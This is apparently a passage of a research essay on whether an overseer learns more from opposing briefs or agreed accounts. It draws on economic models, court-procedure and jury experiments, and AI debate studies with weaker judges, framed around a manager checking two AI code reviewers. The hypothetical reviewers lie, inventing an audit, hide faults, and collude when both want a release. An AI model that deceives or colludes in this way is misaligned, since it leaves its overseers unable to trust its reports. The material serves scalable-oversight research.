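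However, she can test a model far more thoroughly than a court can test a scientist. She could plant known faults in past changes, as she might to test B, and run the same case twice with A's and B's names swapped to see whether the answer changed. These results would be useful only if the model could not tell the test cases from real ones.

The manager would still need someone to check each report for errors. Each reviewer could brief the neutral model and see what the other had told it, as the parties do in England, and then challenge its findings, as they can in the United States. A would have a reason to disprove a finding that the software creates a new reference number for every repeat, and B would have a reason to disprove a finding that the numbers match. Either reviewer could then show the manager the log.

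## Which facts reach the judge: the incentives worked out

People will seriously challenge a neutral report only if they gain by doing so, and briefs and agreed accounts depend on motives too. The facts that reach the manager depend on what each reviewer wants and who has the power to exclude them. Economists have modelled both since the 1980s, often with courts in mind.

### The two reviewers in numbers

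Suppose the manager first thinks the change is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the odds that it is safe are 1 to 1. For each fact she learns, she uses Bayes' rule and multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that fact is for a safe change than for an unsafe one. If 90% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe ones pass all their tests, a pass multiplies the odds by 3. If 10% of safe changes and 60% of unsafe ones leave a path like the silent bank untested, that fact divides the odds by 6. Together the two facts give odds of 3 to 6, or a 33% chance that the change is safe. These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that, among safe changes and among unsafe ones, neither fact makes the other more or less likely.

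A could also lie, for example by writing that an outside firm has audited the new code when none has. If the manager believed this, the claim would favour "safe" by 4 to 1.

| What happens | Odds of safe to unsafe | Chance of safe |
|---|---|---|
| The manager learns every true fact and nothing false | 3 to 6 | 33% |
| Party argument, and the false claim stands | 12 to 6 | 67% |
| Party argument, and B rebuts the false claim | 3 to 6 | 33% |
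| Agreed account, and either reviewer can veto any line | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Agreed account that must include every true fact | 3 to 6 | 33% |
| Either procedure, and both reviewers want release | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The same, and both also vouch for the audit | 12 to 1 | 92% |

Under party argument, A reports the passing tests and B reports the untested path, because each fact helps the reviewer who reports it. A also invents an audit for the same reason. B can refute this lie by showing that no audit took place, and the manager can protect herself by ignoring any audit for which A cannot produce the report.

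With a free veto, A strikes out the untested path and B strikes out the passing tests. B also blocks the audit, so the manager never reads the lie, but she learns nothing that bears on her decision. Bargaining does not help. B would sign both true lines because together they lower the chance of safety to 33%, and A refuses for the same reason. When the reviewers want opposite decisions, any set of lines that changes the manager's estimate hurts one of them, and that reviewer will not sign. She can't infer anything from the missing lines either, because two such reviewers would give her an empty page whatever they knew.

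At 50%, her estimate is the same as when she started, and her decision depends on how cautious she is. If she releases only when she is at least 60% sure, she holds the change back, as she would if she had all the facts. If 40% is enough for her, she releases it.

The choice between these two procedures therefore depends on how often B can expose a lie. Party argument leaves the manager's estimate 33 points too high when B fails to expose the lie, while the veto always leaves it 17 points too high. If A always lies, party argument gives her a more accurate estimate on average as long as B exposes the lie more than half the time.

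A duty to include every true fact, like the US Tax Court's duty to stipulate, overcomes A's veto only if B proposes the line about the untested path. B won't propose it if it also wants the release. Neither a brief nor an agreed account will then mention the untested path, and the manager will be 75% confident in the change when she should be 33% confident. If both reviewers vouch for the audit, she will be 92% confident. Nobody who knows about this breach of the duty has a reason to report it.

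### What rivals reveal

Most of the economic models assume that advisers can hide evidence but cannot fake it, so the main danger in these models is omission. They do not cover A's invented audit.

A judge can sometimes overcome an adviser's omissions without hearing from a rival. Suppose A has a report showing how many of the forty payment situations the tests cover, and the manager knows that A has it. If the report shows forty, A will give it to her. She would then take silence to mean thirty-nine at most, so an A with thirty-nine will show its report too, to avoid looking worse than it is. The same reasoning applies to thirty-eight and so on down. Cabau and Li (2022), in *Verifiability and effective persuasion*, call this the unravelling argument. When the judge knows that the adviser is fully informed, she treats whatever the adviser withholds as bad news, so the adviser withholds nothing.

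The argument fails if A might never have measured the coverage, because an A with a bad report can then pretend to have none. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes this point about a seller whose buyer does not know how much the seller has found out about a product. Cabau and Li cite further results showing that full disclosure becomes possible again if an adviser can prove its ignorance, but never happens if the judge does not know how many arguments the adviser has. The manager is in the second situation, since she does not know how many lines the agreed account should contain.

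In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a shrewd judge who understands the subject and the parties' motives may not need competition. For a judge who lacks that shrewdness or knowledge, competition is not enough in general. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for shrewdness or knowledge, because each side gains by revealing facts that hurt the other.

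This is the most encouraging result in the literature for a weak judge who hears both sides. It holds only if one side knows the fact and can prove it in a form the judge will accept. The manager could read B's proof about the silent bank if it were a list of the tests, but not if it were fifty lines of code.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives advisers more freedom. They begin with no private knowledge and can run any test at no cost, and the judge sees all the results. An adviser acting alone can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. A free veto reverses this, since either reviewer can remove a line but neither can add one alone.

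Gentzkow and Kamenica then make the advisers more competitive by stopping them from colluding, adding more advisers, or making their interests less alike. None of these changes makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. If two advisers have exactly opposed interests, the judge learns everything, provided their payoffs don't change in proportion to her confidence.

With two or more advisers, telling the judge everything is always an equilibrium, meaning that no adviser gains by departing from it alone. This holds even if every adviser would rather tell her nothing, because none of them can keep from her what another reveals. Gentzkow and Kamenica admit that this prediction looks unappealing. They add that when one equilibrium reveals strictly more than another, no adviser prefers the more revealing one. Two reviewers who both want release would therefore presumably settle on saying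 little.

Their judge also reads everything without effort, so no adviser can bury a rival's evidence under useless material. That assumption fails for a manager who has one afternoon and two AI reviewers that can each write a thousand pages. In a more general paper with the same title, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) drop the assumption that advisers can run any test they like, and find that competition may then increase or reduce what the judge learns. Competition is guaranteed not to reduce it only if each adviser can add whatever is missing from the others' evidence. B could not do that if only A had access to the bank's test system.

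### How to read silence

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that the advantage of party argument comes from cases where neither side produces anything useful. He compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties leads to strictly better decisions, even if the lone investigator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can decide who bears the burden of proof. A party's silence can then count against it, as B's does in a debate, whereas an investigator learns nothing from a failed search.

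*Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) gives a formula for how much a judge can infer from a party's silence. Suppose A wants the release and has hired an engineer, and B has hired nobody. The engineer has a 90% chance of finding evidence, and that evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time.

- If the change is unsafe, A stays silent when the engineer finds bad news (72%) or finds nothing (10%), so 82% of the time.
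- If the change is safe, A stays silent when the evidence is misleading (18%) or the engineer finds nothing (10%), so 28% of the time.

If the odds were even beforehand, A's silence therefore lowers the odds that the change is safe to 28 to 82, or a chance of about 25%. If the engineer had only a 50% chance of finding evidence, the figure would be 40%, and with a 10% chance it would be 48%. As A becomes better informed, each further improvement in its information adds more to what the judge can infer from its silence. This fits a finding in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), the working version of Shin's paper, that the returns to better information increase for an interested party but not for a lone arbitrator.

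If B has hired an equally good engineer and is also silent, the two silences cancel out and the manager is back at 50%. Silence from both reviewers helps her only if she knows which one was better placed to find something.

Shin's comparison may also overstate the benefit of using opposing advocates. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that his two advocates receive one piece of evidence each, while the investigator receives only one. Some of the benefit could come from the extra evidence.

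### Who pays for the search

All this assumes that somebody has looked for evidence. A search takes money or effort, and an adviser may not bother. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks whether a decision-maker should hire one person to search for evidence on both sides or two people to search one side each. It assumes that their pay depends on the final decision.

Suppose the company will postpone the decision unless it receives a good reason to release the change or to abandon it. It pays a bonus for a reason that settles the matter. A single reviewer who has found a reason to release has nothing to gain by looking for a reason to abandon. If it found one, the two reasons would cancel out, the company would postpone, and the reviewer would lose the bonus. With two reviewers, each looks for one kind of reason, and neither can lose its bonus by finding one. Dewatripont and Tirole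 conclude that two advocates gather the evidence more cheaply than one reviewer.

Kim points out that this result is limited because the lone reviewer in the model isn't impartial. It wants any decision except postponement. A neutral expert on a fixed fee wouldn't have this bias, but might also have little reason to search hard.

Kim's own model compares having the litigants hire experts with having the judge hire them. Each litigant can hire one expert and the judge can hire two. All the experts are equally good and cost the same. The litigants can hide an expert's findings but not falsify them. Each litigant wants to win whatever the truth is, while the judge wants to be right.

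The size of the effects depends on the numbers. Take the same engineers as before, and suppose the manager starts out 60% confident that the change is safe and will release it unless B produces evidence against it. Count a win as worth 100 points to a reviewer, and a correct decision as worth 100 points to the manager. Kim's formulas then give these results:

| Cost of an engineer | If the reviewers hire | Wrong decisions | If the manager hires | Wrong decisions |
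|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 points | Two | 19.4% | Two | 17.6% |
| 4 to 13 points | Two | 19.4% | One | 22% |
| 13 to 18 points | One | 22% | One | 22% |
| 18 to 40 points | One | 22% | None | 40% |
| Over 40 points | None | 40% | None | 40% |

When engineers cost little to hire, the manager does better by hiring her own. Suppose A's engineer finds that the change is unsafe and B's engineer finds nothing. A hides the result, B has nothing to show, and the manager releases the change. If both engineers had worked for her, she would have held it back. Kim proves that when both arrangements use two experts, a judge who hires her own is always strictly more accurate than one who relies on the opposing sides' experts.

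With one engineer, the error rates are equal in this case. B hides a report that the change is safe, but the manager would release the change with or without it, so the omission doesn't change her decision.

When an engineer costs between 18 and 40 points, only a reviewer thinks hiring one is worthwhile. The manager values a report less because a mistaken one might turn her against a safe change. B doesn't have this worry, because B still wins the argument if a report against the change is mistaken. B's bias is useful in this range because it leads B to hire an engineer, whose evidence cuts the error rate from 40% to 22%. In this example, failing to search for evidence reduces accuracy far more than hiding findings does.

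Kim assumes that the manager's experts are as good at finding evidence as the reviewers' experts. Under that assumption, the low cost of running AI reviewers seems to put the manager in the top row and favour advisers of her own. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, drop the assumption. In their model, the parties know more about the case than a neutral investigator does, but the judge hears only the most favourable evidence from each party. The investigator reports the average of what it finds, and neither system is better in every case.

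### Advisers who lean the same way

The results that favour party argument depend largely on the parties having opposed interests. Wolinsky's *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts* (1999, published as a journal article in 2002) studies experts who share the same preferences, which differ from the judge's. Its conclusions are more favourable to advisers who talk to each other before reporting to the judge.

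Suppose three reviewers each check one part of the payment software. Each can prove that its part works but cannot prove that it doesn't. The manager wants to release the change if at least two parts work, and will hold it back if she learns nothing. The reviewers are more cautious and want it released only if all three parts work. If the other two report honestly, a reviewer's good result affects the decision only when exactly one of them also has a good result, since reporting it would bring the total to two. The manager would then release a change that the reviewer wants to stop, so the reviewer keeps quiet. The others reason in the same way, and Wolinsky shows that the manager learns nothing useful.

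If the reviewers confer first, they know how many parts work. When all three do, they want the release as much as she does and show her the proof. She still misses the cases where exactly two parts work, but she is better off than before. Wolinsky finds that she can learn even more if the experts confer only within certain subgroups. If she can also commit in advance to how she will respond to their reports, she can sometimes get her preferred decision in all but one possible situation.

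Conferring does not always help. Elliott, Golub and Kirilenko (2014), in *How sharing information can garble expert's advice*, study experts who all dislike mistakes but disagree about which are worse, and who each give only a recommendation. Sharing information makes the experts better at avoiding the errors they care about, yet in one simple setting it leaves the decision-maker worse off. If A and B pool their evidence and then both recommend release, the manager learns that the combined evidence satisfied both of them. She doesn't learn what each one found, so she cannot weigh it by her own standards.

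As a remedy, Cabau and Li let Wolinsky's cautious experts prove bad results instead of good ones. A reviewer now wants to report any fault it finds and can do so, but it cannot invent one. The manager can therefore learn everything even though the reviewers never confer. In general, this requires that experts can prove the kind of fact that supports their shared bias and cannot fake it.

This suggests that if A and B both want the release, the manager should ask for proof of good news, such as a log from an independent test system for each of the forty situations. She should treat any missing log as a test that nobody ran. Neither reviewer could produce a log for the silent bank, so her estimate would fall from 75% to 33% even if neither volunteered the problem. This works only if the silent bank is on her list. Otherwise, she won't notice that its log is missing.

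The tone of the procedure has little effect on these figures. Two hostile briefs with the lie removed and a courteous joint statement that must contain every true fact both give 33%. An equally courteous statement gives 50% if each reviewer can veto lines, and 75% if both want the release. Other ratios would change the percentages, but a free veto between opponents would still leave the judge with her original opinion, and advisers with a shared interest would still give her only the facts that suit them. So before choosing between briefs and a joint statement, the manager should find out what each reviewer gains from a release and whether either can keep a true fact from her.

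## What experiments with people have found

The economic models assume that advisers calculate what each fact is worth to them and that the judge draws the right conclusions from what they report. Researchers have tested both assumptions with volunteers playing advisers and judges, and people often behave differently from the models. Experiments on group discussion have also found that honest advisers who want the right answer can still fail to use a fact that only one of them knows, a kind of omission the models don't include.

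### Who searches, and what the judge receives

Supporters of adversarial trials claim that a lawyer who wants to win will find more facts than one who only wants a fair result. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this on 104 first-year law students. Each acted as a lawyer in a case about a tavern fight, in which the judge had to decide whether Adams acted in self-defence when he stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him to the floor. The students bought facts from the experimenters with points that they thought would affect their pay, and each extra fact took more points than the last. They then chose which facts to send to the judge.

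Half the students worked for one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The other half worked for the court, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters also set the share of favourable facts a student would find at 25%, 50% or 75%.

The partisan lawyers searched harder than the court's lawyers only when they seemed to be losing. When 25% of the facts were favourable, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the court's lawyers. Otherwise the two groups did not differ significantly. Lind and colleagues suggest that a partisan who is ahead has little reason to keep paying for facts. A already has 412 passing tests, so it would probably stop early too, while B would keep looking.

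The partisan lawyers reported almost nothing that hurt their own side, while the court's lawyers reported roughly the mixture of facts they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would receive. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of facts that favoured Adams, and the second is the percentage that favoured Zemp. Where only one lawyer was partisan, that lawyer worked for Adams.

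| The two lawyers | Facts they found | Facts the judge received |
|---|---|---|
| Both worked for the court | 50–50 | About 50–50 |
| Both worked for the court | 25–75 | About 25–75 |
| One worked for each man | 50–50 | About 50–50 |
| One worked for each man | 25–75 | About 36–64 |
| One for Adams, one for the court | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One for Adams, one for the court | 25–75 | About 33–67 |
| One for Adams, one for the court | 75–25 | 88–12 |

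Every kind of pair gave the judge between 18 and 20 different facts on average, so two partisans did not supply more than other pairs, though a larger share of their facts favoured the side with the weaker evidence. Lind and colleagues see a possible benefit in this. If the first facts found are unrepresentative, extra searching by the side they disfavour partly corrects the imbalance. But if those facts are representative, the judge will underestimate the stronger case, and she cannot tell which has happened.

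The last three rows show how the manager could be misled. If B reports everything it finds, including the passing tests, and A reports only good news, the combined evidence will make the change look safer than it is. A candid reviewer does little to offset a partisan one unless the manager knows which is which, so she should find out whether both reviewers had the same instructions.

In this experiment, nobody could lie, the lawyers never saw each other's evidence, and no judge decided the case. So it tests how advisers select facts, but not whether an opponent can expose a falsehood or whether a judge reaches a better verdict.

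Adversarial procedure can also be expensive. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment comparing it with inquisitorial procedure, in which the court leads the investigation. Parties spent more on litigation under adversarial rules, but they also settled more cases.

### When the decisive fact stays hidden

Shin's case for party argument depends on judges holding silence against whichever side was better placed to find evidence. Actual judges may not reason this way. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) compared the two procedures under different distributions of private information. A companion paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000), examined what people decided when the crucial facts never came out.

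They did not make the inferences that Shin described. Those who had heard an adversarial case instead tended more strongly to split the disputed sum equally. For the manager, the equivalent would be to release the change to half the customers, which would limit the damage but ignore whatever she could have learned from A's silence. If she wants silence to count against a reviewer, she should probably write down that rule before reading the briefs.

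### Two experts, one of whom wants you to be wrong

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, used maths problems from the SAT, an American college admissions test, to measure whether advice made decisions more accurate. Their 324 participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem or leave it blank. They gained 50 cents for a correct choice and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

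A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters chose two people at random for each problem, showed them the correct answer, and had each tell the rest which answer to pick. One of these experts earned 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every one who got it wrong. The other had the opposite incentives. The listeners knew that one expert was friendly and one hostile, but not which.

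The listeners were 14 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people working alone, although this difference was not quite statistically significant. The improvement came from the cases in which both experts gave the correct answer, where the listeners did 37 points better. When the experts disagreed, there was no clear improvement. In theory, the listeners should have ignored both experts, because a listener cannot tell whom to believe when they disagree, and a hostile expert has no obvious reason to agree with a friendly one who is telling the truth.

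The listeners seem to have assumed that if the two experts agreed, they were telling the truth. This worked well, because there were only two cases in which both experts gave the wrong answer. A hostile expert cannot easily exploit the assumption, because the friendly expert would have to join in the lie and would lose money by doing so. This is some of the best evidence for an agreed account, but it depends on the experts having opposed interests, since two hostile experts could have misled everyone by agreeing.

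Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that competition alone produces enough truth to improve decisions. That is a generous reading of the 14 points, because the hostile experts chose when to tell the truth, and their occasional honesty may have come from boredom or curiosity as much as from competition. An AI adviser trained to win would presumably tell the truth less often.

### Fines, checks and reasons

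Boudreau and McCubbins then changed the rules. In some groups, an expert who lied paid a fine of $1, $5 or $15. In others, the experimenters checked the statements and silently replaced any false ones, either always or half the time. In a third set, the experts argued by each recommending an answer, with three chances to give reasons and respond to the other's, and the listeners then read a transcript.

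Even the $1 fine made experts 41 percentage points more likely to tell the truth than competition alone did, although a hostile expert could earn $5.50 by fooling eleven listeners. With that fine, listeners were 51 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people working alone. The $15 fine did not make experts significantly more truthful than the $1 fine did. Checking half of the problems at random did not make experts more honest by itself, but it did when an expert caught lying also lost $1.

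Argument had a different effect. The hostile expert always lied and the friendly one always told the truth, so listeners always faced a contradiction, but they were still 44 points more likely to be right than people working alone. They must have learned something from the reasons themselves, as supporters of party argument would predict.

In *Competition in the Courtroom*, a second paper on the same experiments, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) examined which listeners benefited and on which problems. They called a listener skilled if the listener's SAT maths score was above the group's median, and a problem hard if fewer than half the control group solved it. The table gives their estimates of listeners' average earnings per problem, in cents. One estimate is above the 50-cent maximum because the estimates come from a statistical model.

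| What the listeners received | Less skilled listeners | Skilled listeners | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No statements | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| A statement from each expert | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Statements and an exchange of reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Statements, with a $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Statements, with a $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
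| Statements that the experimenters checked half the time | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| Statements that the experimenters always checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

Exchanging reasons helped a lot on easy problems, but on hard ones it helped no more than two statements without reasons. If nobody left an answer blank, average earnings of 12 cents per problem correspond to 62% correct answers, and 36 cents to 86%. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons on hard problems were either too difficult for most listeners to follow or gave way to accusations of lying.

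This is discouraging for a weak judge, and it fits Jiang and colleagues' view that debate helps only as much as the judge can learn from it. Two reference numbers in a log would be easy for the manager to judge, but fifty lines of code would be hard, and a longer exchange may not help her.

The figures for hard problems are rough, however. When the experimenters checked half the time and fined liars, listeners earned 43 cents on hard problems with a $1 fine but 14 cents with a $2 fine. A larger fine is unlikely to have made the advice worse, so much of that gap is probably noise. The finding about reasons is somewhat more reliable, because listeners earned the same 12 cents in a second version that charged the experts $1 each time they argued.

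Fines and checks worked better on hard problems, but the experimenters could impose them only because they already knew the answers. The manager doesn't know the answers. She can penalise a reviewer for a false statement about the log or for a fault that customers later discover, but not for an error that nobody finds.

A more recent experiment casts further doubt on whether competition alone improves decisions. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari gave senders the same information but conflicting interests, and made misreporting costly. They compared decision-makers who heard from one sender with those who heard from two. Adding a second sender did not improve the decisions, and competition left the senders worse off.

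Differences between the two experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict Boudreau and McCubbins. Boudreau and McCubbins compared two experts with none, while Albertazzi and colleagues compared two senders with one who already had some reason to be honest. The senders also reported privately, so neither could answer the other, much as in double consultancy. The results are compatible if a second, opposing adviser adds little unless the advisers can reply to each other or the judge can check what they say.

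### Experts who testify together

Concurrent evidence, or hot-tubbing, is supposed to make experts less partisan and help judges choose between them. The US National Science Foundation paid for three experiments on these claims. The project report, posted on the grants database Grantome, gives no sample sizes.

In the first, people with training in clinical psychology assessed whether a defendant was legally responsible for his part in a bank robbery. Some had leaned towards the prosecution beforehand and some towards the defence. The researchers assigned them to testify as ordinary party experts, as concurrent experts or as experts appointed by the court. Those on the prosecution's side judged the defendant more responsible than those on the defence's side did, and the gap was no smaller when they testified concurrently. The court's experts were less biased, and their earlier leanings did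 not affect their ratings. Forty years before, Lind and colleagues had also found, with law students, that people who worked for the court reported more neutrally than people who worked for a side.

The second experiment gives more support to concurrent evidence. Members of the public watched a one-hour re-enactment of a robbery trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. The researchers varied the strength of the evidence, the experts' credentials and the amount of jargon. The jurors' judgments about the defendant's responsibility followed the expert with better credentials when the experts testified separately, regardless of the strength of the evidence, but credentials made no difference when they testified together. In this experiment, separate testimony carried more of the risk that Justice Davies had warned about in joint sessions, that a judge might side with the more authoritative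 expert.

For the third, lawyers read the CVs of six possible experts and rated how much they would like to hire each. They gave the most biased experts the highest ratings, yet 56% chose a highly credible expert with little bias. Their choices were the same whether they expected separate or joint testimony. In this exercise with CVs, joint testimony therefore didn't push lawyers towards experts who refuse to concede anything, as Edmond had predicted, or towards fairer ones, as reformers had hoped.

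Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, found less benefit for jurors. They gave an insanity case to 150 people from a jury pool, and varied the form of the testimony and whether the court had appointed the experts. Neither affected the verdicts. Joint testimony made the defence's experts seem more credible but did not help jurors understand them. The jurors' existing attitudes to the insanity defence affected their verdicts, their opinions of the experts and how well they understood the testimony.

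Both results may be right, because joint testimony might weaken the effect of an impressive CV without weakening a belief the juror held before the trial. In that case, having A and B explain themselves together would help the manager when one of them comes from a more famous developer, but not when she had already decided to release the change.

Specific criticism may be more useful than a change of format. In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), mock jurors heard two opposing scientific experts, one of whom relied on much better research. Everyone heard a cross-examination about the experts' credentials, and half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker research. Individual jurors who heard about those flaws were more likely to side with the better expert. This supports letting advisers attack each other, but only where the attack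 is sound. The lawyer did not invent flaws in the good research, which an unscrupulous opponent might do.

The jurors then deliberated in groups that had to reach a unanimous verdict. Groups were more likely to reach the right verdict when the jurors who already favoured it spent more of their time discussing the experts' credentials. Salerno and colleagues think this talk persuaded members who had not followed the science. People can therefore reach the right conclusion for a poor reason, and a judge who sees only the verdict would not know why they reached it.

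### Honest groups that miss what one member knows

Psychologists usually study omission among honest advisers with a test called the hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985 in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Researchers give some facts to every member of a group and each of the other facts to only one member, so that each member's own facts favour the wrong option but the full set favours the right one.

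Four reviewers of the payment software could easily end up in this position. All four know that the tests pass, that the code is tidy and that the company can withdraw the change quickly. Each has also noticed one problem that the others missed, so each has three reasons to release the change and one reason not to. Together they have three reasons for release and four against, but they will discover this only if every reviewer mentions the problem that he or she alone noticed.

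Groups often fail to do so. They spend their time on what everyone already knows, and often choose the option that the shared facts favour. In 2012, a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 25 years of these experiments and found the same pattern. More people can bring up a shared fact, and the others can confirm it when they hear it. Nobody else can confirm a fact that only one person knows, and that person may see little point in raising it if the group already agrees.

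An agreed account is vulnerable to the same problem. The four reviewers could in good faith sign a statement that contained three true lines and mentioned no faults. No one would have vetoed anything, so a rule against vetoes would not help. The manager could ask each reviewer for a separate list of concerns before they talk, then compare those lists with the joint statement. But reviewers who have put their concerns in writing may find it harder to concede.

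She could also build disagreement into the discussion. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan tried this in 1986 in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, which compared three ways for a group to recommend a business strategy:

- In devil's advocacy, some members make a proposal and the others criticise it.
- In dialectical inquiry, two subgroups argue for opposing proposals that rest on opposing assumptions.
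- In the consensus method, the members discuss the question freely until they agree.

Both methods that required conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision. Every group finished with a joint recommendation, so the experiment suggests that an agreed account will be better if its authors had to argue first. It does not show that a judge should receive two opposing briefs.

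In experiments on court procedure, by contrast, subjects who could choose a procedure invariably preferred the adversarial one, whatever they were used to at home, according to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003). People may prefer an adversarial process when they are parties to a lawsuit and agreement when they have to keep working together.

### How far the results carry over

Researchers have had to choose between realistic cases and known answers. Mock trials resemble the decisions that judges and juries make, but nobody can say for certain whether a fictional defendant was insane, so researchers measure whether jurors respond to the strength of the evidence. Boudreau and McCubbins could count correct answers, but they accept that a one-minute maths problem looks nothing like a trial. A finding that appears in both kinds of experiment deserves more weight. For example, specific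 reasons helped judges who could follow them, both in the easy maths problems and among Salerno and colleagues' individual jurors.

Agreement was probably more reliable in the maths experiments than it would be between AI reviewers. The experimenters had shown both experts the correct answer, so the experts could lie but could not be mistaken. If A and B share blind spots, they could make the same mistake, and trusting their matching statements would be much less safe.

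The effect of small fines may not transfer to AI models either. A student who gives up a likely profit to avoid a $1 fine may do so because they dislike being caught lying in front of an experimenter. An AI model might not share that dislike. If so, a penalty would have to outweigh what the model gains in training from a successful lie.

Short tasks may also understate how useful argument can be. Listeners had one minute to choose an answer, and could not question the experts or come back the next day. The manager, however, could ask B to explain its objection in simpler terms. But A could also use the extra time to construct a more convincing defence, and would probably be better at this than an undergraduate.

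Boudreau and McCubbins also chose new experts for every problem, so nobody could build a reputation. Jurors are in a similar position, since they usually meet an expert witness only once. But the manager will deal with the same two models every week, and can keep a record of which objections turned out to be justified. If she plants known faults, she can also compare how often she decides correctly from their briefs and from their joint statements.

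## AI debate experiments with weaker judges

Planting faults would give the manager cases whose answers she already knows. AI researchers test debate in much the same way, using questions with known answers. They keep the answers from the judge and count how often the judge is right after hearing the advisers. To make the judge weaker than the advisers, the early experiments hid information from the judge, and most later ones used a less able judge.

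### Hidden stories and verified quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. With GPT-4 in place of the human advisers, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consultancy, so debate made no clear difference.

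A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported clear gains from AI debaters on the same kind of story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after consultancy. AI judges were right 76% and 54% of the time, respectively.

In both experiments, software marked word-for-word quotations from the story as genuine. These quotations were a small set of facts that neither side could dispute. Unlike the statements in an agreed account, they did not require anyone's agreement.

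Khan and colleagues tested what these quotations contributed by giving AI judges only the arguments, only the quotations, or both. Judges did worst with arguments alone, because an adviser defending the wrong answer could make up a different story. They did best with quotations alone, because adding arguments helped the side that was wrong. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read.

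For these AI judges, most of the benefit came from the undisputed facts, and the persuasion undid some of it. This supports giving a weak judge facts that neither side can deny. It doesn't show that the sides should agree on which facts to present, because each adviser chose its quotations to win. Khan and colleagues also expect debate to work only where advisers can supply verified evidence of some kind.

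More quotations don't make up for omissions. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, yet judges made more mistakes with consultants. In 52% of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

### When the judge can see everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Their main finding was that the gains from debate were smaller and less consistent when judges could see the same material as the advisers. Part of the earlier benefit had probably come from showing the judge passages it couldn't otherwise read, rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

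Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic still helps. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a computer program or solved a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model from the same developer then decided whether the solution was correct. Under consultancy, the judge read only the solution and the proposer's defence of it.

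They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. The F1 score for "faulty" is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the proportion of solutions the judge called faulty that were faulty, and recall (R) is the proportion of faulty solutions it caught. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for "correct".

Suppose 70 of 100 software changes are sound and 30 are faulty. A judge that approves all of them is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 82 out of 100 for sound changes but zero for faulty ones, so its macro-F1 is 41. A judge that approves 60 of the sound changes and rejects 20 of the faulty ones is right 80% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 76.

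Debate raised macro-F1 by about 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairings of models, and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the gains shrank to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than under consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones.

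*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is an expanded account that adds three pairings on mathematics. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100.

| Task, advisers and judge | Solution only | Solution and defence (consultancy) | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
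| Logic: Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B, judged by 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B, judged by 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B, judged by 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B, judged by 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
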